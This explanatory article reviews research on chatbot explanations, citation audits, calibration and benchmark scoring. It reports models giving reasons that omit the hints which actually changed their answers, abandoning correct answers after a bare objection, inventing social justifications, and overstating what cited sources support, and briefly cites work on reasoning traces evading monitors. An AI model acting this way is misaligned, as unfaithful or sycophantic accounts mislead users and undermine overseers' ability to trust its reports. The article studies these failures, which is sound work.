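Explanations seem to help most when readers can follow an argument they couldn't have produced. In Palod and colleagues' study, people judging problems they said they could not solve were correct 47 per cent of the time with the answer alone and 59 per cent with the reasoning trace. On problems whose answer they said they knew, accuracy was 80 per cent with the answer alone and 64 per cent with the trace. Some of these groups are very small, but the pattern is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' study, in which the students were already good at checking answers and gained nothing from justifications.

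Not knowing the answer isn't enough, however, because most participants in the experiments by Kim and by Steyvers didn't know it either. The tasks differed in what the reader could check. A reader who sees 17 × 6 = 112 in a solution can find the mistake without looking anything up. But when Theta stated that skin is 64 per cent water, the reader had to know the figure already or look it up. For factual questions, an explanation without a source mostly adds claims to take on trust, which would explain why sources helped with wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' work when explanations did not.

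The kind of explanation may also matter. Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong, and Steyvers and colleagues also had models explain answers already chosen. A model told to defend a wrong answer will give points in its favour, so its explanation is less likely to contain the mistaken step than working that leads up to the answer. But Kim and colleagues found their explanations resembled ChatGPT's ordinary replies, so the difference may be small in practice. Only Palod and colleagues compared the two kinds directly. People accepted 58 per cent of wrong answers with an explanation written afterwards and 54 per cent with the original trace.

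Readers also need to find checking worth the effort. Zhu and colleagues cite one study in which simpler explanations reduced overreliance, and another, by Runtao Zhou and colleagues, in which a more readable layout helped people find errors. Zhu and colleagues' own restyled justifications did not help model judges in the same way, perhaps because models don't get tired of reading. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that links can reduce overreliance even though few people inspect the evidence behind them.

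*Behavioral Indicators* planted false information in a chatbot's replies and logged how people used them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises the results for 77 people who answered quiz questions, summarised articles and planned trips. Those who accepted little of the false information tended to read the task carefully. Those who accepted a lot often skipped that step, copied whole paragraphs from the chatbot and kept returning to its replies. They sometimes hesitated over a false claim before accepting it.

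## Tests of whether citations and stated reasons are accurate

A chatbot's justification can be well written but unreliable. The page it cites may not contain the claim, or the reasons it gives may have played no part in producing the answer. When a user objects, the chatbot may also abandon a sound answer and give equally fluent reasons for a different one. Citations are the easiest part to test, because anyone can open the page and check whether it contains the claim. Researchers can't look up what caused an answer, so they have to infer it from experiments.

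### How an audit checks citations

An auditor splits an answer into separate claims and reads the sources cited for each one to see whether they support it. Two scores summarise the result: citation recall, the share of claims that their cited sources support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support the claim they accompany.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) credits Liu and colleagues with introducing these measures for search engines that write their own answers. They found that these search engines often cited pages that did not support the claims. Gao and colleagues built an automatic version, ALCE, which tests whether a claim follows from the cited passage.

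Suppose a chatbot gives the owner of the failing phone four claims and three links.

| Claim | Link | What the linked page contains |
|---|---|---|
| Phone batteries lose capacity as they age | A | The same statement |
| This battery should keep 80 per cent of its capacity for 500 full charges | B | The same figures |
| Heat speeds up the loss | C | Advice about cold weather only |
| A replacement costs about £80 | None | |

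The sources support two of the four claims, so recall is 50 per cent. Two of the three links support the claims they are attached to, so precision is 67 per cent. If the model deleted link C, precision would rise to 100 per cent while recall stayed at 50, so a model can score high on precision by citing very little. If it instead added an irrelevant second link to the first claim, precision would fall to 50 per cent and recall would not change.

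Neither score measures whether a claim is true. Heat wears out batteries, so the third claim is true despite its useless link, and page B's figures could come from an unreliable source. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that followed the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage in the source and the source's reliability.

### Error rates in 2026

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the accounting firm PwC, is the broadest recent audit. The team had 14 models search the web and write cited reports, then tested whether each citation's link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the specific facts. A program extracted the links, and a model judged the last two tests. The table shows seven of the models.

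| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The last column is close to citation precision, since it covers only claims with a link. The links almost always lead to a real page on the right subject, but for most of these models the page fails to support the claim between 40 and 60 per cent of the time. A quick glance at the page would therefore be falsely reassuring. Newer models were not reliably better, as Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5.

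The audit may overstate the share of unsupported claims. When a link came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to every earlier sentence in the passage that had no link of its own. If the link in a four-sentence paragraph was meant only for the last sentence, the audit could record one supported claim and three unsupported ones. The researchers checked only 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand. The study describes 130 research questions, but each model may have been given only about 30, because the share of questions for which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one-thirtieth.

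Other audits have produced quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 per cent for Claude with search. The paper also cites DRACO, a 2026 test of 100 tasks based on real use of Perplexity, on which the best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality. The audits have different rules for what counts as a claim, which link it is matched to and how well the source must support it, so a ranking within one audit is more informative than its percentages.

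Model judges are another source of error. A 2026 study of climate information by UNESCO and University College London tested whether models could tell if a piece of evidence supported or refuted a scientific claim. They were right only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, according to Heath (2026) in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*. The judge in an automatic citation audit does much the same task, though matching a direct statement of fact to a page is usually easier than matching a scientific finding to a hypothesis.

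### More searching and weaker support

Onweller and colleagues also limited how many times two of the models could use their tools. With two uses, the cited pages supported 79 per cent of GPT-5.4's claims and 80 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's. With 150 uses, the figures were 17 and 58 per cent, although the links still worked and the pages were still relevant. The researchers suggest that a model with too much material mixes up what it read in different places. It may also write more detailed reports after more searching, and precise claims are harder to support than general ones.

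Some errors arise when one agent passes material to another. Many research assistants consist of several agents, which may separately search, summarise and write. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) compares this process to a game of telephone and traces each unsupported sentence to the agent that introduced the mistake. Fixes aimed at those agents raised citation recall by about five percentage points and precision by three to seven. These gains are useful but would leave most of the errors in Onweller and colleagues' table uncorrected.

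### Conclusions that go further than their sources

A report can mislead even when every citation is accurate. For example, a model that has read three trials in which a drug worked and two in which it didn't may cite only the first three and conclude that the drug works. Each citation supports the sentence before it, but the five trials together support a weaker conclusion.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this smoothing. Their method extracts a report's main conclusions and has two agents search all the documents the report cites. One looks for evidence that supports each conclusion, and the other looks for evidence that limits or contradicts it. The method groups the findings by topic, and a judge scores the conclusion from 1, for a fair summary, to 5, for a fundamentally misleading one. A score of 3 or more counts as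 material smoothing, and 4 or more as severe.

In one case, a report concluded that building images from tokens, small units like the word fragments in text, looked more promising than the method behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. A paper it cited found that people preferred the token-based images, but a table in the same paper showed that the token-based model scored lower than the competing model on an automated test.

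The table gives the results for the largest of the four question sets, with about 65 reports from each system.

| System | Fair summary | Material smoothing or worse | Severe smoothing or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with search | 37.0% | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with search | 37.0% | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with search | 19.1% | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST | 18.1% | 55.2% | 11.6% |
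| Claude Sonnet 5 with search | 13.8% | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 12.0% | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 1.6% | 93.4% | 35.3% |

These systems are newer than the ones in the PwC audit, but at least 22 per cent of every system's conclusions were materially smoothed across all four question sets. The absolute rates depend on the method, because an agent told to find limitations will nearly always find some, and the judge must then decide whether leaving them out changed the conclusion. The differences between systems are more informative, since the same sceptical agent was used for every system.

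Singha Roy and colleagues found that systems which cited more documents tended to smooth more, with Gemini at the extreme. Within a single system, however, the number of documents made almost no difference, which fits poorly with the idea that extra material is itself the problem. But the two studies measured different faults, and Onweller and colleagues set the amount of searching, while in Singha Roy and colleagues' study it varied with the question.

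Luna opened only 19 per cent of the pages it cited. The researchers found that reading full documents could reduce smoothing, yet Luna was one of the two systems that smoothed least. It presumably got some information about the unopened pages from the extracts that search engines display.

### Why a reason need not be the cause

A language model writes its reply in order, and each word can depend only on the text before it. If a model writes "B" and then explains why, the explanation cannot have influenced the choice of B. It may still accurately describe what did, but nothing in the process requires it to. The model is now continuing text that includes its answer, and a fluent continuation of "The answer is B because" is an argument for B, whether or not B is right.

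Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is more likely to reflect how it reached that answer than reasoning written afterward, because the model can use each step in the next. If a problem takes several multiplications, for example, the model has to keep track of the intermediate results, and it can do so by writing them down. However, a model may have effectively settled on an answer before it starts writing, in which case the steps only justify that answer.

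Researchers usually tell these cases apart by asking a question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions and had them reason before answering. In one condition the user suggested an answer, and in another the correct option in every worked example was (A). These hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations for answers that followed a hint, and only one mentioned the hint. The others gave reasons drawn from the question.

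Reasoning models do better but still omit most hints. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning trace 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

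A hint that gives away the answer is the hardest case for faithfulness, because the model can use it without writing out any reasoning. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that reasoning traces are more revealing when a task is too hard to do without them. A trace may reliably show how a model reached the total on a tax return but not why it recommended one accountant over another. Hint tests also detect only the influence that the researchers planted, so a model that mentions the hint could still be leaving out others.

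### Asking for a reason can change the choice

When a user repeats a question and adds "explain your reasoning", the request itself may change the answer. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested this with 20 models that chose between pairs of gambles, such as a 70 per cent chance of $100 and an alternative. Each model gave its choice alone, with a one-sentence reason, or with a short mathematical justification. The researchers repeated each version ten times to compare how often the model picked each gamble.

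Asking for an explanation affected conversational models most. Giving a one-sentence reason moved most of them closer to always picking the gamble with the higher average payoff, but asking for mathematics often moved them back. The researchers suggest that models without training in mathematical reasoning may write more without reasoning better. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception, since both kinds of explanation moved it away from picking the higher average payoff. More than half of the reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, hardly changed.

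The study used only three basic pairs of gambles and did not compare models that explained first with models that chose first. The change could therefore come from the written reasons, if the model wrote them before choosing, or from the wording of the request, which can affect a model before it writes anything. Either way, an explanation from a second run may not apply to the first. For example, a bank that wanted to know why a conversational model had flagged a payment would need to have asked for the reason when the model flagged it.

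### Reasons for answers that changed

Explanations are especially doubtful when a model has just changed its answer. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, studied such changes in six small open models, using multiple-choice questions from seven collections. Each model answered a question, was shown a few lines of text, and answered again. In the main test, there were six lines, each reading "The answer is X", where X was the wrong option the model had rated most likely. Hu and Qu varied who, if anyone, appeared to be speaking.

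| What the model saw before answering again | Right answers it gave up |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| An option that did not exist, with no speaker | 15.2% |
| The right answer, with no speaker | 25.7% |
| A wrong answer from numbered people | 57.4% |
| A wrong answer, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| A wrong answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |
| A wrong answer in a retrieved reference | 80.4% |

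Hu and Qu show that most of this behaviour remains when there is no group, although earlier work had described it as conformity to one. Text that looked like a reference was as persuasive as a panel of professors, which matters for chatbots that search the web because much of the text they retrieve is presented that way. When the repeated answer was right, the models were swayed almost as easily and corrected 63.1 per cent of their initial mistakes.

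The researchers asked the models to justify their new, wrong answers and collected 3,578 justifications. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, sorted them into four groups. When the inserted lines had named no speaker, 95.0 per cent of the justifications gave reasons from the content of the question and 0.8 per cent just repeated the answer. Only 1.4 per cent acknowledged any reconsideration. The remaining 2.9 per cent cited other people or a consensus, although nobody had mentioned either.

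The 2.9 per cent figure is imprecise. If about a third of the justifications came from this condition, it represents roughly 35 of them, so a handful of labelling errors would change it noticeably. One of the researchers labelled 60 examples without seeing the judge's labels, and the two agreed with a kappa of 0.75 on whether a justification invented a social source. The researchers describe the test as exploratory. Appeals to other people were more common when the prompt contained speakers, at 12.1 per cent with numbered people and 22.5 per cent with experts. Hu and Qu count these as inventions too, but a model that cites the experts after reading their opinions may be giving the true reason.

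The 95 per cent figure matters more, but it is not the share of changes that the inserted answer caused, because the models were unstable anyway. Even when six lines repeated the right answer, the models abandoned it in 25.7 per cent of cases. If wrong lines were equally disruptive, that disruption could account for about two-fifths of the changes. The inserted answer would still have caused most of them, and the justifications almost never acknowledged it.

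These models had between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chatbots. The researchers also read each answer as a single letter, with no reasoning before it. Larger models that reason before answering might keep to right answers more often or explain their changes more honestly, though the hint tests suggest that honest explanations are far from guaranteed.

### Climate answers under pressure

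*Can We Trust AI on Climate Information?* (November 2026), the climate study mentioned above, tested how well larger models keep to the facts. The best of them answered 88 to 96 per cent of textbook-style questions correctly, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by presenting invented evidence.

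Global Issues reports that every model gave up some of its correct answers, and a few came to agree that something other than carbon dioxide was the main cause of global warming. Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure from users. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first objection, before the user had offered any evidence.

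Eight-tenths of a fall of 31 to 35 points is 25 to 28 points, so a bare objection overturned roughly a quarter of the answers, not eight in ten. That is still a lot for a remark that contains no argument. A model may correctly explain why carbon dioxide matters, but if "I don't think that's right" is then enough to reverse its conclusion, the conclusion did not depend on that explanation.

The results do not show which chatbots are most easily swayed because, as Illingworth (2026) points out in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, the report names only two of the 15 models in this experiment and gives no separate results for any of them. Illingworth tried the same three kinds of pressure on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations about three false claims. None of the three changed its answer at the first objection, and Claude and Gemini opened every reply by repeating that the claim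 was false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped calling the claim false in five of nine conversations, four of them after the user claimed to be a climate scientist. Three claims are too few to rank the products, but the retest suggests that some widely used chatbots change their answers less under simple disagreement than the report's averages imply.

A model should not defend every answer, because users are sometimes right to correct it. A fair test would therefore challenge both right and wrong answers and reward a model for changing only the wrong ones. The small models in Hu and Qu's study would have done badly on such a test, because they switched from right answers to wrong ones at almost the same rate as from wrong to right.

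### When an unfaithful reason is still useful

Many people who use a chatbot care more about whether its answer is right than how it produced that answer. For them, an unfaithful reason can still be a good argument. A student who guesses the answer to a geometry problem from the teacher's expression and then writes a valid proof has still proved the answer. Likewise, if link B in the phone example contains the figure of 500 charges, the page supports the claim whether the model retrieved it before or after writing the claim.

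This reply holds where the reader can check the argument and a wrong answer would rarely pass the check. Suppose an answer has an even chance of being right, and a model can produce a convincing argument for 95 per cent of its right answers and 90 per cent of its wrong ones. Reading such an argument raises the probability that the answer is right only from 50 to about 51 per cent (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51). If the reader checks the argument and only 5 per cent of wrong answers pass, an argument that passes raises the probability to 95 per cent. The numbers in this example are invented, but they show why 95 per cent of the justifications in Hu and Qu's study could argue from the question without protecting the reader, since every one of them defended a wrong answer.

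Mathematical proofs, computer programs that come with tests, and quotations with a link all allow this kind of checking. Research reports could allow more of it. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that a report should link each key claim to the specific evidence for it and display contradictions instead of hiding them, and that checking should be easy enough to do routinely. Such a report would be useful regardless of how the model reached its conclusions.

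The reply is weaker for questions of judgement, where true and relevant points exist on both sides. A manager might ask a chatbot which of two applicants to interview, and it might recommend the first because of their eight years' experience. The manager can confirm the experience from the CV. But if the model chose the first applicant because that CV came first, it could have given an equally accurate reason for choosing the second. Checking the stated reason would not reveal the effect of the order, but swapping the CVs and asking again might.

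A correct explanation can still mislead users if it leaves out the real cause of the model's answer and they need to know that cause. For example, a user may tell a chatbot that their new glasses must be causing their headaches, and the chatbot may agree and correctly explain how a wrong prescription strains the eyes. The user will probably take this as a second opinion. But if the model agreed only because the user suggested the idea, the user has no more reason to blame the glasses than before they asked.

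## Tests of whether stated confidence matches accuracy

If a chatbot writes that a user's new glasses are "probably" causing their headaches, the reader needs to know how reliable that "probably" is. The model may be uncertain about which glasses the user means, if they own one pair for reading and another for driving, about whether the glasses are the cause, or both. The user can easily say which pair they mean but can't settle whether it is causing the headaches, although their answers about symptoms might provide evidence. "I'm 70 per cent sure" doesn't distinguish between these uncertainties, even though uncertainty about the pair calls for a question to the user and uncertainty about the cause calls for a search, a hedge or an abstention.

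Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, measured the first kind of doubt in a puzzle game. A person describes the pieces to place, and the model picks from 24 similar pieces that the person can't see. The researchers asked models to assign each piece a probability of being the one described. When instructions went from very detailed to vague, the reported doubt rose from the equivalent of an even split among about four pieces to an even split among sixteen, and errors rose from 0 to 77 per cent. Lookalike pieces raised errors from 19 to 50 per cent but barely changed the reported doubt. The models also seldom acted on their doubt by asking for clarification, which GPT-4.1 did on 3.5 per cent of turns and GPT-5 on 16.7 per cent.

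### Measuring calibration

To test calibration, researchers group answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that were right. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90 per cent confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60 per cent, of which 55 are right. The gaps are 20 and 5 points, and their average is 12.5. This average is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

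ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group *b* and N is the total. Papers usually write the result as a fraction, here 0.125, and zero is perfect.

The ECE depends on how the answers are grouped. If 80 of the answers at 60 per cent had been right, both gaps would be 20 points and the ECE would be 0.20. But if all 200 answers were put into one group, average confidence and accuracy would both be 75 per cent, and the ECE would be zero.

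A calibrated model may still be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 60 per cent of the time and reports 60 per cent confidence in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use its confidence to decide which answers to check. The ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is called discrimination, and is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. Assigning confidence at random scores 0.5, and the model with 200 answers scores 0.58.

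The Brier score reflects both abilities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The same model scores 0.25, the score it would get by giving a probability of 50 per cent every time.

### Four ways to read a model's confidence

| Method | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
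| Token probabilities | Access to the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Many companies withhold them, and training can push them close to 1 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Several runs, and a way to tell whether two answers mean the same | A model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it every time |
| Stated percentage | A request in the prompt | Some models give nearly the same high figure to everything |
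| Hedging words | Only the ordinary reply | "Probably" has no fixed value, and models use it inconsistently |

Researchers also combine the first and third methods by asking the model whether its own answer is true and reading the probability it assigns to "true". This method is called P(True).

No method of measuring confidence is best for every model. In the puzzle game, token probabilities averaged 0.97 when only 53 per cent of the placements were right, an ECE of 0.44. The belief the model reported when asked had an ECE of 0.15. By contrast, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that the token probabilities of small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, separate right from wrong answers much better than their stated confidence, which is near the maximum over 90 per cent of the time whether or not they are right.

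Most users see only a model's hedging words, which have the weakest support as a measure of its confidence. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which phrases such as "I think" did not track the model's internal certainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews other work in which models hedged little because they tended towards answers that sounded helpful and decisive.

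### Wrong answers held with high confidence

A warning triggered by low confidence can't catch errors made with high confidence. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls a wrong answer a delusion if the model's confidence in it exceeds the model's average confidence in its right answers. The table gives the share of wrong answers that were delusions on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

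| Measure of confidence | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 20.8% | 23.4% | 25.5% | 32.2% |
| Agreement among answers | 32.1% | 41.9% | 20.1% | 53.2% |
| P(True) | 48.6% | 71.9% | 35.3% | 77.8% |
| Stated percentage | 77.8% | 29.8% | 62.0% | 38.8% |

The larger models made fewer errors, but they made a larger share of those errors with high confidence by every measure except stated percentages, which improved with size. However, this definition of high confidence exaggerates the problem for any measure that hardly varies. If a model says "95 per cent" almost every time and occasionally gives a lower figure, its average for right answers is just under 95, and its stated confidence is above that average for nearly all its errors. The 77.8 per cent for the small Qwen model may mean only that its percentages contain little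 information.

The models' later behavior is better evidence of conviction. When Xu and colleagues asked the models to reconsider, the models kept these errors more often than other wrong answers. The same was true after the models were fine-tuned to say "I don't know".

In a separate experiment with questions about fictional entities, the training data contained, for each high-confidence error, an average of 27 similar questions with the same wrong answer. Removing close matches from the training data cut such errors from 0.7 to 0.1 per cent of answers. The model had apparently learned the pattern too well, which would explain why it was confident in these wrong answers.

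Outside information helped more than reflection. With 20 relevant passages to read, Llama 3.1 8B made high-confidence errors in 2.6 per cent of its answers, down from 7.3 per cent, and its accuracy rose from 69 to 88 per cent. Keeping only the answers that three other models endorsed reduced high-confidence errors further, to 1.2 per cent, but left correct answers to 31 per cent of the questions.

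### Phrases that shift confidence

The wording of a model's reasoning may also affect its confidence. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, had seven open models reason through multiple-choice questions and then measured the token probability of the chosen option. They used a regression to find short phrases that went with high or low confidence. Surprisingly, "maybe", "perhaps" and "options hmm" went with high confidence, while "let check", "subtract" and "denote" went with low confidence.

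This doesn't show that the phrases caused the difference, because "subtract" and "denote" are typical of maths problems, which may be harder. Ozaki and colleagues therefore told the models to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence. ECE fell in six of the seven models and stayed the same in the other. They take this as evidence of a causal effect.

But ECE also fell in five of the seven models when the researchers told them to use those phrases. For Phi-4 mini, a small Microsoft model, it fell from 0.285 to 0.128 with the phrases banned and to 0.132 with them encouraged. Encouraging them also cut the model's accuracy from 66 to 25 per cent. With accuracy that low, an ECE of 0.132 means its average confidence was at most about 38 per cent, even though it had been told to use phrases that supposedly raise confidence. The experiment shows that an instruction about wording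 can change a model's confidence, but it doesn't establish that these phrases raise it.

### Stated confidence in recent models

For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and had 15 models answer each one and state their confidence as a percentage. Some questions needed careful calculation or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for information a model was very unlikely to have, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing at random and always stating 25 per cent confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875.

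| Who answered | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.121 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated, but it tied with Opus 4.6 to three decimal places. The volunteer's result is better evidence that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration. Gemini was right 82.7 per cent of the time and would have scored 0.143 by giving that figure as its confidence in every answer. The volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, was right 70.5 per cent of the time and would have scored 0.208 the same way. The volunteer actually scored 0.105, which took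 a much better sense of which answers were doubtful, though one person is a small sample.

The better models were underconfident on the unknowable questions, stating 25 per cent confidence although their guesses were right more often than that. Models may be better at identifying questions that nobody could answer than at detecting errors in their own calculations.

Models are much worse at predicting whether they can solve a hard problem. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling. It gave a probability for each and then tried to solve them. After the researchers removed unclear entries and those already solved, 87 remained. The model's forecasts averaged 61.7 per cent, but it settled nine of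 the 87 (10.3 per cent), and the ECE was 0.513.

| Forecast | Conjectures | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

The forecasts were useful for choosing which open conjectures to try first. Conjectures rated at 75 per cent or more were over three times as likely to be solved as the rest, and the AUROC was 0.714. These figures are based on only nine solved conjectures, some of which shared a method of proof.

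The design also makes the overconfidence look worse than it would on a random set of problems. If a forecaster guesses too high on some problems and too low on others, the ones it rates highest will mostly be ones it overrated. This selection is unlikely to explain a 51-point gap. However, a user who asks a model to suggest promising projects gets suggestions selected in the same way.

### Effects of training and reasoning

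Pre-training encourages calibration because the model scores best when it gives each possible continuation its true probability. Later training has different aims. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pre-training, but less closely after reinforcement learning.

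Newer open models show a similar change. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared successive versions of four of them. On multiple-choice questions, confidence exceeded accuracy by 9.3 percentage points more after preference training than after fine-tuning on example dialogues. This may be partly because raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes.

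Training on problems with checkable answers can have the same effect without any raters. When only correct answers are rewarded, a lucky guess earns as much reward as a sound solution, and there is no reward for being uncertain. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that such training raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B on competition maths from about 0.88 to above 0.98, including on problems it got wrong. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes a method that avoids this problem by also training the model's confidence estimate. Accuracy and calibration both improved in maths and programming.

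Evidence on the effect of longer reasoning at the time of answering is mixed. GPT-5 had a better Brier score with standard or high reasoning than with low, although some of that gain may come from getting more answers right. Yona and colleagues cite other studies in which extended reasoning led to more false statements and fewer appropriate abstentions. Longer reasoning may lead a model to find its mistake or to produce more arguments for it.

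### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues also blame the way developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a model with a 30 per cent chance of being right scores an average of 0.3 points by guessing and none by saying "I don't know" or asking a clarifying question. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers choose between models and training methods partly by these scores, so they tend to favour models that guess.

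One proposed remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. For example, a right answer could earn 1 point, a wrong answer could lose 3 and an abstention could score 0.

| Chance of being right | Expected score for answering, no penalty | Expected score for answering, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −1.8 |
| 70% | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |

With a penalty of *L*, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above L / (1 + L), which is 75 per cent here. The rule also exposes overconfidence. The model from the calibration example would answer whenever its confidence was 90 per cent. If that confidence were accurate, it would gain an average of 0.6 points a question, but because it is right only 70 per cent of the time, it would lose an average of 0.2.

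In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this on four leading models with 4,326 short factual questions. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The safeguard cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49 to 42 per cent, so it looked harmful under ordinary scoring. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. Without the safeguard, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

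### Objections to the scoring argument

The arithmetic shows that guessing raises a model's expected score under ordinary scoring, but not how much of models' guessing this incentive causes. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations. One is a proof that no computable model can be right about everything, and the other is that preference training rewards replies people like. All three could be true at once, and new scoring would address only the scoring incentive.

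A model might also fail to follow the stated rule. Moon gave the rule to 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstentions from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50 to 90 per cent changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, so the models had responded to the format and ignored the threshold. The threshold still had little effect when Moon told them the exact probability that an answer was correct. The four leading models did abstain more as the penalty rose, so this failure may be limited to smaller models.

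Yona and colleagues object that abstention discards correct answers. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model with a typical AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25 per cent must withhold 52 per cent of its correct answers to reduce that rate to 5 per cent. They would rather the model answer with a hedge that reflects its actual uncertainty, which they measure by whether it would give the same answer if asked again. This keeps the useful answers, but it doesn't help with the errors that Xu and colleagues studied, which a model may repeat every time it is asked.

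Real users also don't state a penalty for wrong answers. Someone who asks about a drug dose expects the model to know that a mistake is serious, and Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without a stated penalty are closer to ordinary use. Their scheme covers only answering and abstaining, not asking clarifying questions. They give the example of a user who asks about phones but means landlines. A reply about mobile phones could be accurate but useless, and a penalty for factual errors would not discourage it.

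### What readers do with expressed doubt

Poelitz and colleagues also tested whether hedges change people's decisions. They showed 210 people recorded moves from the puzzle game and asked whether they would accept each one. When people saw only the model's usual message, they accepted 78 per cent of the wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones. When the message described the chosen piece precisely and included a hedge if the move was wrong, they accepted 36 per cent of the wrong moves and still accepted 74 per cent of the right ones.

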